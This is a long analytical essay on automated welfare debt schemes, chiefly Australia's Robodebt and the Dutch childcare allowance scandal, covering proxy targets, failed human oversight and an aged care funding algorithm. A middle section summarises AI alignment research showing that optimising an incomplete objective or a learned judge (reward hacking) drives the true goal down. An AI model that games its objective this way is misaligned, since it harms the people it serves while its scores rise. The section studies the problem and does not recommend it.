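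The break-even requirement did not create the practice of full recovery, but it gave the agency a financial reason to keep it. The scandal eventually cost the state far more than the fraud that had alarmed it. The University of Antwerp contrasts the roughly €10 million lost in the Bulgarian case with a €500 million fund for the victims. That fund was too small, because paying the promised minimum of €30,000 to 44,000 parents comes to €1.32 billion.

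### A thousand flagged people

In this invented example, an agency's software flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 owe A$1,000 each and 700 owe nothing. The agency can have an official check each case, at a cost of A$100 per case, or send automatic demands, at a cost of A$10 per demand. The checks are always right, and everyone who owes money pays under either method. Half of the people who owe nothing also pay when they get a demand, because they are frightened or cannot find their payslips.

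| | Check every case | Send automatic demands | Send demands and refund all wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the method | A$100,000 | A$10,000 | A$10,000 |
| Collected from the 300 who owe | A$300,000 | A$300,000 | A$300,000 |
| Kept from the 700 who owe nothing | A$0 | A$350,000 | A$0 |
| Net gain | A$200,000 | A$640,000 | A$290,000 |

If the agency keeps the wrongful payments, sending demands automatically scores much better on efficiency than checking them first. It still scores better if the agency refunds every dollar, because not checking saves A$90 a person. The accounts do not count the 700 people who received false demands.

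The agency could put a price on each wrongful accusation. With full refunds, sending the demands comes out A$90,000 better than checking, but the agency wrongly accuses 700 people. It would prefer to check only if the price exceeded A$90,000 ÷ 700, or about A$129. Without refunds, the price would have to exceed about A$629.

The necessary price also depends on facts unrelated to how badly the agency treats anyone. If the software improved so that 900 of the 1,000 people really owed money, the agency would still save A$90,000 by not checking, but only 100 people would be wrongly accused. Protecting them would then require a price above A$900 per person. A fixed price therefore protects innocent people less as they become rarer among those flagged. If the agency keeps wrongful payments, the price must also rise with the size of the alleged debts. With the original 700 innocent people and alleged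 debts of A$5,000 each, it would have to exceed about A$2,600.

In practice, refunds cost money to process because staff have to answer complaints and reopen files. If this cost more than about A$257 for each of the 350 people who paid money they did not owe, the automatic demands would be the worse choice on purely financial grounds.

A ban on demands without evidence of a debt rules out the second and third columns, whatever the price. The agency then checks every case and gains A$200,000. It may still automate the letters if they ask for information without asserting a debt. Officials will still make mistakes when they look at evidence, but a rule that nobody may be wrongly accused would stop debt collection entirely.

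Under this protection, pursuing small debts can cost more than it recovers. If the 300 debts averaged only A$200, checking all 1,000 cases would cost A$100,000 and recover A$60,000. The agency would break even only if the debts averaged about A$333. Below that, an agency under the ban would have to lose money or let valid debts go, and letting small debts go may well be the right choice.

The example's assumption that half of innocent people would pay is plausible given Robodebt, which collected money from nearly nine in ten of the people it made unlawful claims against. Some of them did owe something, so this is not the payment rate among innocent people, but it suggests that a government demand is an effective way to get money whether or not there is a debt.

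### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the idea more generally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Before 2015, the number of debts Centrelink raised was a reasonable measure of how many overpayments it had found, because an officer normally looked at the evidence before raising a debt. Once software could raise debts without that evidence, the department could increase the number of debts without finding more overpayments.

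People arguing publicly about the scheme made the same mistake. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the department that sent the letters had released figures showing that about 80% of those sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department that sent the letters disputed. Counting only that 20% as errors assumes that the debts were genuine, but most people who had gone through the online system by January 2017 had debts based on averaging. In the next version of the scheme, which required a manual step before averaging, about 48% of the people who received letters had no debt. Other things changed too, so the manual step may not explain the whole difference.

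In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which optimising a measure can go wrong, and two of them fit Robodebt well. The first is that a relationship may hold in familiar conditions but fail in extreme ones, as when the department applied what it had learned from 20,000 carefully chosen files to more than 800,000. The second is that people may increase a measure that was only a sign of what they wanted. Overpayments lead officials to raise debts, but officials can also raise debts where no overpayment occurred.

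Some measures are less likely to reward wrongful demands. For example, an agency could count only debts that an independent reviewer had upheld, so software could not increase the count simply by sending more letters. The agency would still be tempted to send the reviewer only the easy cases.

### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a simplified model to prove two theorems about how bad the results can get, which Goodhart's law does not specify. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine changes the world to score as highly as it can. Because resources are limited, it eventually has to trade some attributes for others.

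The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase something in the objective, so it would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. A simpler version of their arithmetic applies to a benefits agency that can produce two things, savings and fair treatment. Suppose the squares of the two amounts can add up to at most 100, and the public values the sum of the amounts themselves.

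| Savings | Fair treatment | Total value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agency that starts at the top of the table and pursues only savings will at first make the public better off, because it gives up a little fair treatment for a lot of savings. Later it gives up a lot of fair treatment to save very little. Managers who evaluated the policy after its first year might reasonably conclude that it was working.

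In the table, the damage stops when fair treatment reaches zero. The second theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Under certain conditions, any fixed objective that omits something will eventually leave the person worse off than any level they name. The first condition is that a missing attribute can fall far enough, and the second is that, for any level of value, the achievable states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that any state very different from the current one is either impossible to reach or worse than that level. Diminishing returns help produce this second condition, because each further unit of savings is then worth less compared with what it uses up.

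The model's assumptions limit what the theorems can show about a welfare department. Every attribute in the model uses up resources, but some forms of respect do not. Asking a question in a letter, for example, costs no more than making an accusation. The machine in the model also pursues its objective to the limit, while Robodebt's managers achieved a small fraction of theirs. And people can change a department's objective, at least in principle. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect that an agency that leaves fair treatment out of its objective will do more harm as it gets better at collecting money, but they do not prove that a savings target made wrongful demands inevitable.

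Later research found similar results in other settings. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that a machine that can adopt any policy, including random mixtures, can score higher on almost any proxy that differs from the true objective while doing worse on the true objective. The exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that scores every policy equally. The same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models to score well on an imperfect imitation of a judge. The judge's own scores first rose and then fell, like the totals in the table.

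One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to require the machine to keep every attribute missing from its objective at its starting level. Any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain for the person. For Robodebt, this would have meant automating the letters and calculations while keeping the old standard of evidence. Somebody has to know which attributes are missing, but the department's previous practice was a good guide.

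The person can also revise the objective regularly or switch the machine off. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The person can do better if the machine wastes nothing, the objective includes what matters most at the time, and the world does not change faster than people can react. Robodebt did not meet the last condition, because the department expanded it before anyone had properly evaluated the earlier versions.

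### Three explanations of the failure

One explanation is that the people in charge wanted correct payments but set savings as the objective, without noticing the difference. If so, we would expect them to have changed course once they learned what was happening. The early history of Robodebt gives this view some support. Officials designed it in a hurry, consulted no welfare groups and gave little thought to how people would receive the letters.

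By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts. Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, made the system easier to use but left averaging and the reversed burden of proof in place. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission accepted that Tudge felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but it thought he could have investigated and taken the problem to a more senior minister. The scheme continued for almost three more years, which is hard to explain as an oversight.

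A less charitable explanation is that ministers wanted this objective. The royal commission found that the proposal was "precisely responsive to the policy agenda" of the social services minister, Scott Morrison, who had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". This is good evidence that ministers wanted savings and a tough approach, but weaker evidence that they wanted false debts, because the proposal that Cabinet approved did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that officials would assess income in the same way as before.

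The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing that proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or by Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department. The royal commission had been more critical of both. It concluded that Morrison failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. It also concluded that Campbell stayed silent, knowing that the proposal was misleading, that Morrison wanted the scheme, and that the savings depended on averaging. These findings are compatible, since someone can fail in their duties without being corrupt. Together they suggest that ministers chose the target and officials hid what meeting it would require.

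The third explanation, that the schemes were simply inefficient, appeals to anyone trying to persuade a finance ministry, but it only partly fits Robodebt. That scheme lost money largely because the government had to refund payments. The savings estimate of A$406 million appears to allow for the A$746 million in refunds, since it is well below what the government had collected. If so, the government would have finished about A$181 million ahead had it kept those payments, even with all its other costs.

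Robodebt was therefore inefficient in two ways. It fell far short of its forecast, and would have done so even if nobody had challenged it. It also made an overall loss, probably only because people did challenge it. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff. Competent management would not have solved the problem, because a better-run version would have been cheaper and might have sent even more demands without evidence.

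The second explanation fits Robodebt best from 2017 onwards, when the people in charge could see the trade-off and kept the scheme. The first has more force in 2015, at least for the members of Cabinet who did not know about averaging. The evidence is thinner for the Dutch case. The University of Antwerp reports that the government wanted faster recovery after the Bulgarian fraud, and that automation increased the backlog it was supposed to reduce, which supports the third explanation. But many officials also believed that the statute required full recovery, and the courts agreed with them, so a better objective might have changed less than it would have in Australia.

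### Whether dignity can have a weight

Kant's distinction between price and dignity seems to rule out assigning any value to *p*, as does the German Federal Constitutional Court's refusal to weigh dignity against other goods. On this view, calculating a price at all in the thousand-person example is a mistake, whether the agency settles on A$100 or A$5,000.

A defender of weights can reply that agencies already make such trade-offs without admitting it. Every benefits office must decide how many people will answer its telephones, and each extra employee costs money that could go to claimants. If officials refuse to put a number on being heard, they may end up treating its value as zero, as Robodebt's planners apparently did when they left a telephone number off the letters.

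Courts and governments also set compensation for wrongs of this kind, as in the fixed payments of A$1,750 under the 2026 Robodebt settlement. If the agency in the example had to refund all 350 wrongful payments and add A$1,750 to each, it would owe A$962,500, and the automatic demands would be by far the worse method financially. But an agency compares methods before it knows whether it will have to pay. If it put the chance at less than about 46%, the demands would still have the higher expected return. Robodebt's victims waited years even for their refunds, and by then many of the responsible ministers and officials had moved on.

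When the state pays compensation, it acknowledges that it did wrong, and a person who accepts the money would not necessarily have agreed to the treatment at that price. If an objective includes a weight for the wrong, officials can use it to decide in advance when the wrong is worth committing. The right weight would also be hard to find. Economists often value things by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but someone living on benefits can pay very little, so an agency using that method would put a low value on the harm of humiliating poor people.

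The most defensible arrangement is probably to use constraints for some decisions and weights for others. Constraints should settle what an agency may do to a person, such as whether it can demand money without evidence. Weights can help it choose among acceptable procedures, such as whether to spend more on telephone staff or on clearer letters. Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme fit this division. The Commission wanted officials to document the assumptions behind their savings forecasts, which would improve the calculation. It also wanted them to stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless legislation expressly allows otherwise. That rule would apply however much money was at stake.

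A constraint still needs someone to enforce it. Robodebt ran for four years even though Australian law already had the rule that would have settled the thousand-person example.

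## Why warnings, courts and reviewers did not stop the two schemes

Human oversight is people's ability to notice, question, correct or stop what a system does. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scheme both had many people in a position to do this, and several correctly identified in writing what was wrong years before either government changed course.

Effective overseers need information about what the system does, the competence to recognise its faults, the authority to change its results, enough time to examine them, and independence from the people whose work they are judging. They also need a reason to act, since an official who expects trouble for reporting a problem will often leave it to someone else. None of these makes up for the lack of another. For example, a compliance officer who has read every payslip still cannot correct an error without the authority to cancel the debt.

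### The legal advice of 2014

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt: the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services, which oversaw the legislation. In late 2014 Human Services outlined its idea to Social Services. At least seven months before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at Social Services correctly advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law.

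LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the royal commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. According to SBS, Human Services sought its own legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

Social Services sent a summary of its objections in January 2015. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a Human Services manager passed it to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD", and the next draft of the brief to ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the need for legislation. The version Scott Morrison signed in February said that the law would have to change, but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed.

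Cabinet's budget committee had the authority to stop the scheme, but it had little time and no information of its own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes six to eight weeks of constant meetings of four to six hours each. The social services portfolio alone had 51 proposals. Ministers worked from the finance department's summaries and usually paid "scant regard" to the attached documents. The commission thinks that competent independent legal advice would very likely have kept ministers from approving the scheme unless the law was changed. That seems right if the lawyer had seen the whole plan, but one who read only the proposal that went to Cabinet would not have known about the averaging.

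Two of the officials who developed the proposal, neither of them a lawyer, sincerely believed that averaging the income of people who did not reply was the same in principle as the department's old practice of averaging as a last resort.

### Staff who handled the cases

Some officials had doubts from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy experts, lawyers or outside groups. Their director agreed but felt there was too little time to hold the proposal back.

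Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw from the files that the new process could not find the information needed to calculate a debt properly. From early 2016 Taylor reported this to a supervisor, a help desk and then more senior managers. On 25 January 2017 Taylor wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. The same day, Campbell emailed staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission found that this statement was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The Community and Public Sector Union, which represents Centrelink staff, took its members' complaints to a Senate inquiry that year.

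Frontline staff had the information and skill to spot the fault, but only their managers could act on it, and those managers were expected to deliver savings. Bad news also did not reliably reach senior officials. After the 2015 pilots showed that most people were not responding, officials drafted a brief for Campbell, but a manager decided not to send it. The royal commission could not establish whether Campbell learned of the results another way.

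### The tribunal rulings

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions. In 2016 its members began to set aside debts based on averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the method was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

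The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier or changed its policy, but it did neither. Human Services recalculated each successful applicant's debt as the tribunal directed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme points out that the law required officials to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and that the two departments' own rules called for these cases to go to Social Services. First-tier rulings were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public.

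The head of the appeals branch told the royal commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per person, though the staff had other work. But somebody had read Carney's ruling, because by 18 May 2017 the department's chief counsel had received a list of cases that included it, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. The department had therefore decided that it could not fault the ruling, yet it kept using the method the ruling had rejected.

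### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was independent of both departments and could demand documents from them. In response to many complaints, the office opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 that included the scheme's legality.

Officials from Social Services met the investigators six days later and did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had written the old one. This opinion accepted averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case in support. When the investigators asked in February for the department's legal advice, they received only the new opinion.

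They might never have seen the 2014 advice if Human Services had not separately given them the brief that Morrison had signed, which referred to new legislation. They asked again, and on 1 March Social Services handed over the advice and said that Human Services had since adjusted the process by giving people a chance to correct the figures. The royal commission found this untrue, because the plan had always included that chance.

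In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who approved this reply, had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson for prosecution because key evidence from its own investigation would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared a second official whom the royal commission had also blamed for the deception.

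The deception only partly explains why the inquiry failed. By March the Ombudsman's office had two contradictory opinions from the same department. Louise Macleod, a senior member of the office, testified that the investigators were worried about averaging but could not persuade the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include their concerns in the final report (The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*). According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), a draft had raised questions about legality that the final version left out. Glenn told the royal commission that he had doubted the department's advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal.

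The April 2017 report criticised many technical faults but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful, which probably left the scheme's critics worse off than if there had been no investigation. The royal commission said the report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*).

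A second chance came in 2019, when a new Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, by then the head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might influence a pending court case. He removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised Leon's department that averaging was probably indefensible in that case, but nobody told the Ombudsman.

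The royal commission recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, and the government reported in February 2026 that it had carried this out. The duty should make it harder to withhold documents, but it would not have made a difference where an Ombudsman had the documents and chose to say nothing.

### The outside opinion that stayed a draft

An outside lawyer could have settled in 2017 whether averaging was lawful. That January, lawyers at Human Services looked for arguments in favour of averaging and, according to the Attorney-General's Department, found only weak ones. The chief counsel at Human Services did not advise its leaders to seek an independent opinion, and the royal commission inferred that the chief counsel knew they did not want one. In July the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference. A colleague emailed the chief counsel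 a summary during the talk, and Campbell had a version of it that evening, but Human Services did nothing.

Leon, who took over from Campbell, had the authority to stop averaging. Leon asked the chief counsel more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and the chief counsel said it was. But the chief counsel could not have given a different answer without having to explain why they had not given it a year earlier. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found no corrupt conduct by the chief counsel, but this arrangement was a problem even without corruption.

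In 2018 officials at Social Services read an article by Carney and commissioned advice from Clayton Utz, a private law firm. On 14 August the firm delivered a draft advising that the law did not permit officials to determine someone's benefit by averaging. The department paid the invoice but never had the draft finalised. By custom, the officials who had asked for an opinion decided what to do with it, and the manager responsible left without briefing the minister or the department's head. A more junior official was still asking about the draft in December.

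The draft was 15 months old when the government stopped averaging. Even after receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion, the government took eight weeks to stop. The opinion arrived on 24 September 2019, the minister learned of it on 29 October, and the government announced the change on 19 November.

### The Palmen memo

On 8 March 2017, the same day as Carney's ruling, the Dutch Council of State rejected the tax administration's appeal against a lower court decision that had awarded a parent childcare allowance and damages. The parent had used the childminding agency at the centre of an investigation that officials called CAF-11 Hawaï.

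Sandra Palmen was responsible for legal quality at Toeslagen, the benefits division, and managers had asked her to look at the Hawaï case. Two days after the ruling, she wrote a memo calling the division's conduct culpable and advising it to compensate the parents. According to Nextens, she also wrote that officials had left some parents' objections untouched for more than two years and had used the wrong legal grounds to stop allowances.

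PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) shows that the managers took the memo seriously enough to discuss it within days. Before they did, one of them had a sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had consulted her about appealing and that she would have advised against it. The new version said only that the division could or should have chosen differently.

The managers responded to the advice by setting up a working group to negotiate with a lawyer for some of the parents, so Nextens was a little unfair to report, citing the newspaper FD, that nobody did anything with it. But the group insisted that parents produce evidence before receiving any compensation. The lawyer objected that demands for evidence had caused many of the problems, and suspended the talks in June. Palmen had the information and competence to find the fault, and her managers had asked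 her to look for it, but they kept the authority to decide what to do about it and chose to keep asking parents for proof.

The memo then became almost impossible to find. The managers had discussed it on an away day instead of at a regular meeting, and nobody sent it to the secretary who filed their papers. It had no date, author or addressee. When auditors searched the network drive in autumn 2018 for anything relevant to Hawaï, they searched only the names of files and folders, not the text inside them.

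As late as March 2019, Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, assumed there had been signs of fraud by the parents. A team leader reviewed the case in May, and on 4 June Snel learned that the original investigation had not met the tax administration's own standards. Snel wondered whether anyone had raised doubts before, and a colleague who knew Palmen asked her. She sent the memo that day. Staff mentioned the memo in a fact sheet for Snel, but three days later they replaced the fact sheet with one that left it out. PwC found no clear explanation for this, though people it interviewed thought the memo was omitted because it had never reached the most senior officials.

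Parliament received part of the memo in October 2020 and all of it on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a government letter. In another letter, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, conceded that critical signals from staff had received attention far too late. Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

### The Dutch Ombudsman, the courts and parliament

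*No Power Play but Fair Play* (title translated), the National Ombudsman's August 2017 report on the Hawaï families, directly criticised the agency's treatment of them, unlike its Australian counterpart. But a Dutch ombudsman can only make recommendations. Officials contacted the parents' lawyer again after the report, and the talks failed over the same demand for evidence.

The Council of State could have ended full repayment at any time. It was independent, its judges were experts, and its rulings bound the agency. Yet it upheld the practice until October 2019 because it read the statute as the agency did. Independence from pressure could not correct a mistake that the judges shared with the agency. Lower courts mostly followed the Council, so parents who lost an appeal had usually received the review that the system promised. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the Council accepted that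 it had kept to its strict reading for too long.

The 2020 parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The inquiry did not receive Palmen's memo itself, and parliament obtained the full text only after the public hearings had ended.

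A second inquiry went further back and covered about three decades of policy on fraud and public services, which makes it more useful for understanding the failed checks. Its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), found that all three branches of the state had failed to protect people, and warned that the same thing could happen again. Parliament had demanded a hard line on fraud and passed the law on allowances, so it was partly overseeing its own work.

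### Why individual appeals miss a systemic fault

Australians sometimes won appeals against income averaging, but the government kept using the method. In the Netherlands, parents who appealed against full repayment usually lost, and each ruling made the next appeal harder to win. The tribunal or court in both countries had to decide what one person owed, and nobody had to ask how many other people were in the same position.

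Suppose an agency uses an unlawful method to raise false debts of A$2,000 each against 10,000 people, 2% of them appeal, and everyone who appeals wins.

| | Debts cancelled | Value cancelled | Value still claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only the successful appeals | 200 | A$400,000 | A$19.6 million |
| Apply the rulings to everyone | 10,000 | A$20 million | A$0 |

Obeying every ruling costs the agency 2% of the money. Appealing to a higher tribunal would be riskier, because a published defeat might force it to cancel the rest of the debts. An agency that cares only about recoveries will therefore accept its losses without appealing. It may also be reassured by the 98% of debts that nobody challenged, although people fail to appeal for many reasons besides owing the money. Robodebt's notices, for example, did not explain the debts, so recipients had little idea what to argue.

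The rulings are also easy for the tribunal to overlook. Spread over a year, 200 cases would be about one in 65 of the Australian tribunal's 13,000 decisions, divided among many members who might not know of each other's findings.

The agency can also end the strongest cases before a court rules on them. When Masterton became the first person to challenge averaging in the Federal Court, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero. This helps the applicant but denies a ruling to everyone else with the same kind of debt.

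Individual appeals are still worth having because a person who wins no longer owes the debt. They can also expose a systemic fault if somebody collects the results and has to respond to them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing first-tier rulings that reach significant legal conclusions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

### Experiments on people who review algorithmic advice

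Most of the people in this history judged a whole scheme, whereas laws on automated decisions more often rely on an official to check each result as it appears. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 policy documents that call for such checks: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial types of risk assessment in the United States. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and the strictest require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

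Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Worse, requiring a human check can make a bad system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. Green would instead make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, include evidence that any human check works, and submit the justification for public approval. Human Services would have had difficulty making that case, given what its own comparison had shown about averaging.

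The best-known experiments on civil servants seem to contradict this. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to decide, hypothetically, which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants saw a score for each teacher and other information that conflicted with it. Some were told the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts. In the first study, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts. A second study, with 904 participants, found the same. It also found that participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the experts.

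The third study tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal. They did not defer more to the algorithm either, and they showed no sign of following stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways. It is also easier to be careful with a hypothetical case when there is no backlog.

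These results conflict with Green's conclusion less than they appear to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, so their test would miss someone who trusts both too much. Benefit claimants depend more on whether the official notices that the advice is wrong.

The evidence conflicts on whether people resist bad recommendations from automated systems. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though departing from a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, studied 1,400 professionals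 in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions. Participants followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as a fair one's, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

The difference probably comes from what the reviewers could see. The call workers had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they could form their own view of the risk. Discrimination is hard to detect in a single application because it appears only when someone compares many of them. An official may therefore catch a wrong result in one person's case and still miss a bias across all the cases.

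Workload also affects how well people review automated decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agency that makes disagreement laborious should expect fewer objections, and may mistake this for a sign that the system is accurate.

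The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring applications were in a worse position than the call workers because they could not see why the software had chosen a case. Many Robodebt decisions had no reviewer. Australia has since removed aged care assessors' power to override, even though they do have the relevant information.

### Whether oversight worked in the end

Both governments eventually stopped. Two Australians, represented by a public legal aid service, challenged averaging in the Federal Court, and the government abandoned it. In the Netherlands, the lawyer for the Hawaï parents persisted for years, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered documents, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions until the cabinet resigned over the affair. One could argue that this is how oversight works in a democracy, since no set of checks catches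 every mistake immediately, and that a state that loses in court, repays the money and investigates itself is doing better than most.

These outsiders did have the independence and strong reason to act that the officials lacked. But in Australia the answer was available long before the government acted. Carney's ruling of March 2017 gave essentially the same reason as the Solicitor-General's opinion of September 2019, and the 2014 advice had anticipated both. Thirty-two months after Carney's ruling, the government stopped averaging because it was about to lose in public.

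By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against fewer than a quarter of the roughly 433,000 people the scheme eventually pursued unlawfully. Some of the others had received their debts under the earlier manual version, but most probably received them after the fault became public. When Jarrad Madgwick died in 2019, the Department of Social Services had already had Clayton Utz's draft legal advice for months.

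The harm caused by the delay is harder to calculate in the Dutch case, because parents' debts built up over many years and the two kinds of mistreatment ended at different times. Palmen had wanted to compensate the Hawaï families in spring 2017, but because of the delay they were treated as possible frauds for more than two more years. Outsiders also still depend on the agency for evidence. Lawyers for affected parents have told RTL Nieuws that the authorities do not hand over the underlying documents even when explicitly asked.

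## Whether an official must be able to overrule the result

Australia uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much government-funded help older people get at home. The assessor who interviews the applicant cannot change the funding level the software produces, even if it seems plainly wrong. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care".

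The tool is only partly comparable to Robodebt, because it isn't used to accuse anyone or demand repayments. It applies criteria that are mostly set out in law, and it is meant to give people with the same needs the same funding. This makes it a hard case for anyone who thinks people are owed a human decision, because they can't base their objection on false debts or suspicion.

### How answers become a funding level

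The tool is used in Support at Home, a national programme that began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, using up to 11 clinically validated questionnaires on topics such as mobility, memory and depression. *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that one in four applicants is interviewed by phone and so never meets the assessor.

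An algorithm then turns the answers into one of eight levels of ongoing support. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The algorithm first identifies what the person can do without help, then assesses how well their existing help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. A separate algorithm sets the applicant's priority for receiving the support.

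HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the department insists this is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. That fairly describes the first two layers, whose rules appear in the Aged Care Rules 2025. But the third layer consists of regression equations, which use data to estimate how much each factor should count, and the Rules do not include these equations.

Suppose the cleaner from the earlier examples is now 82 and cannot shower safely alone. A daughter comes every morning to help, so the algorithm treats the need as largely met. The daughter tells the assessor that she is exhausted and will have to stop by Christmas. If no question that counts towards the level covers this, the level stays the same, even when the assessor understands that the help will end.

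This example is invented, but Kathy Eagar, a prominent aged care researcher, has said that only about 20% of the tool's 622 questions affect the algorithm's result. Weisenberger reports that Eagar also gave a Senate inquiry the example of two people whose needs are identical except for a one-point difference in their functional scores. One gets A$80,000 and the other gets A$41,000. The questions that don't affect the result may still be useful, because assessors also write a support plan. But an applicant who answers hundreds of them could reasonably believe that they all help decide the funding.

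### How assessors lost the override

Under official guidance in May 2025, assessors could still accept or adjust the tool's results. But the government had apparently already decided to remove their power to adjust them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision came before the 2024-25 budget, about a year earlier.

The change reached assessors just before the programme launched. A new edition of the assessment manual, which the department planned to announce on 31 October 2025, limited overrides to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors could no longer override the result to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The override button remained in the software, but the department said it would monitor its use and raise inappropriate overrides with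 the organisations that employ the assessors.

In its talking points, the department argued that nobody may recommend or approve a different level because the Rules prescribe the criteria for each one. It also argued that fairness required people with similar characteristics and needs to receive the same funding. A list of expected questions included how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the form, and that the department would monitor the results.

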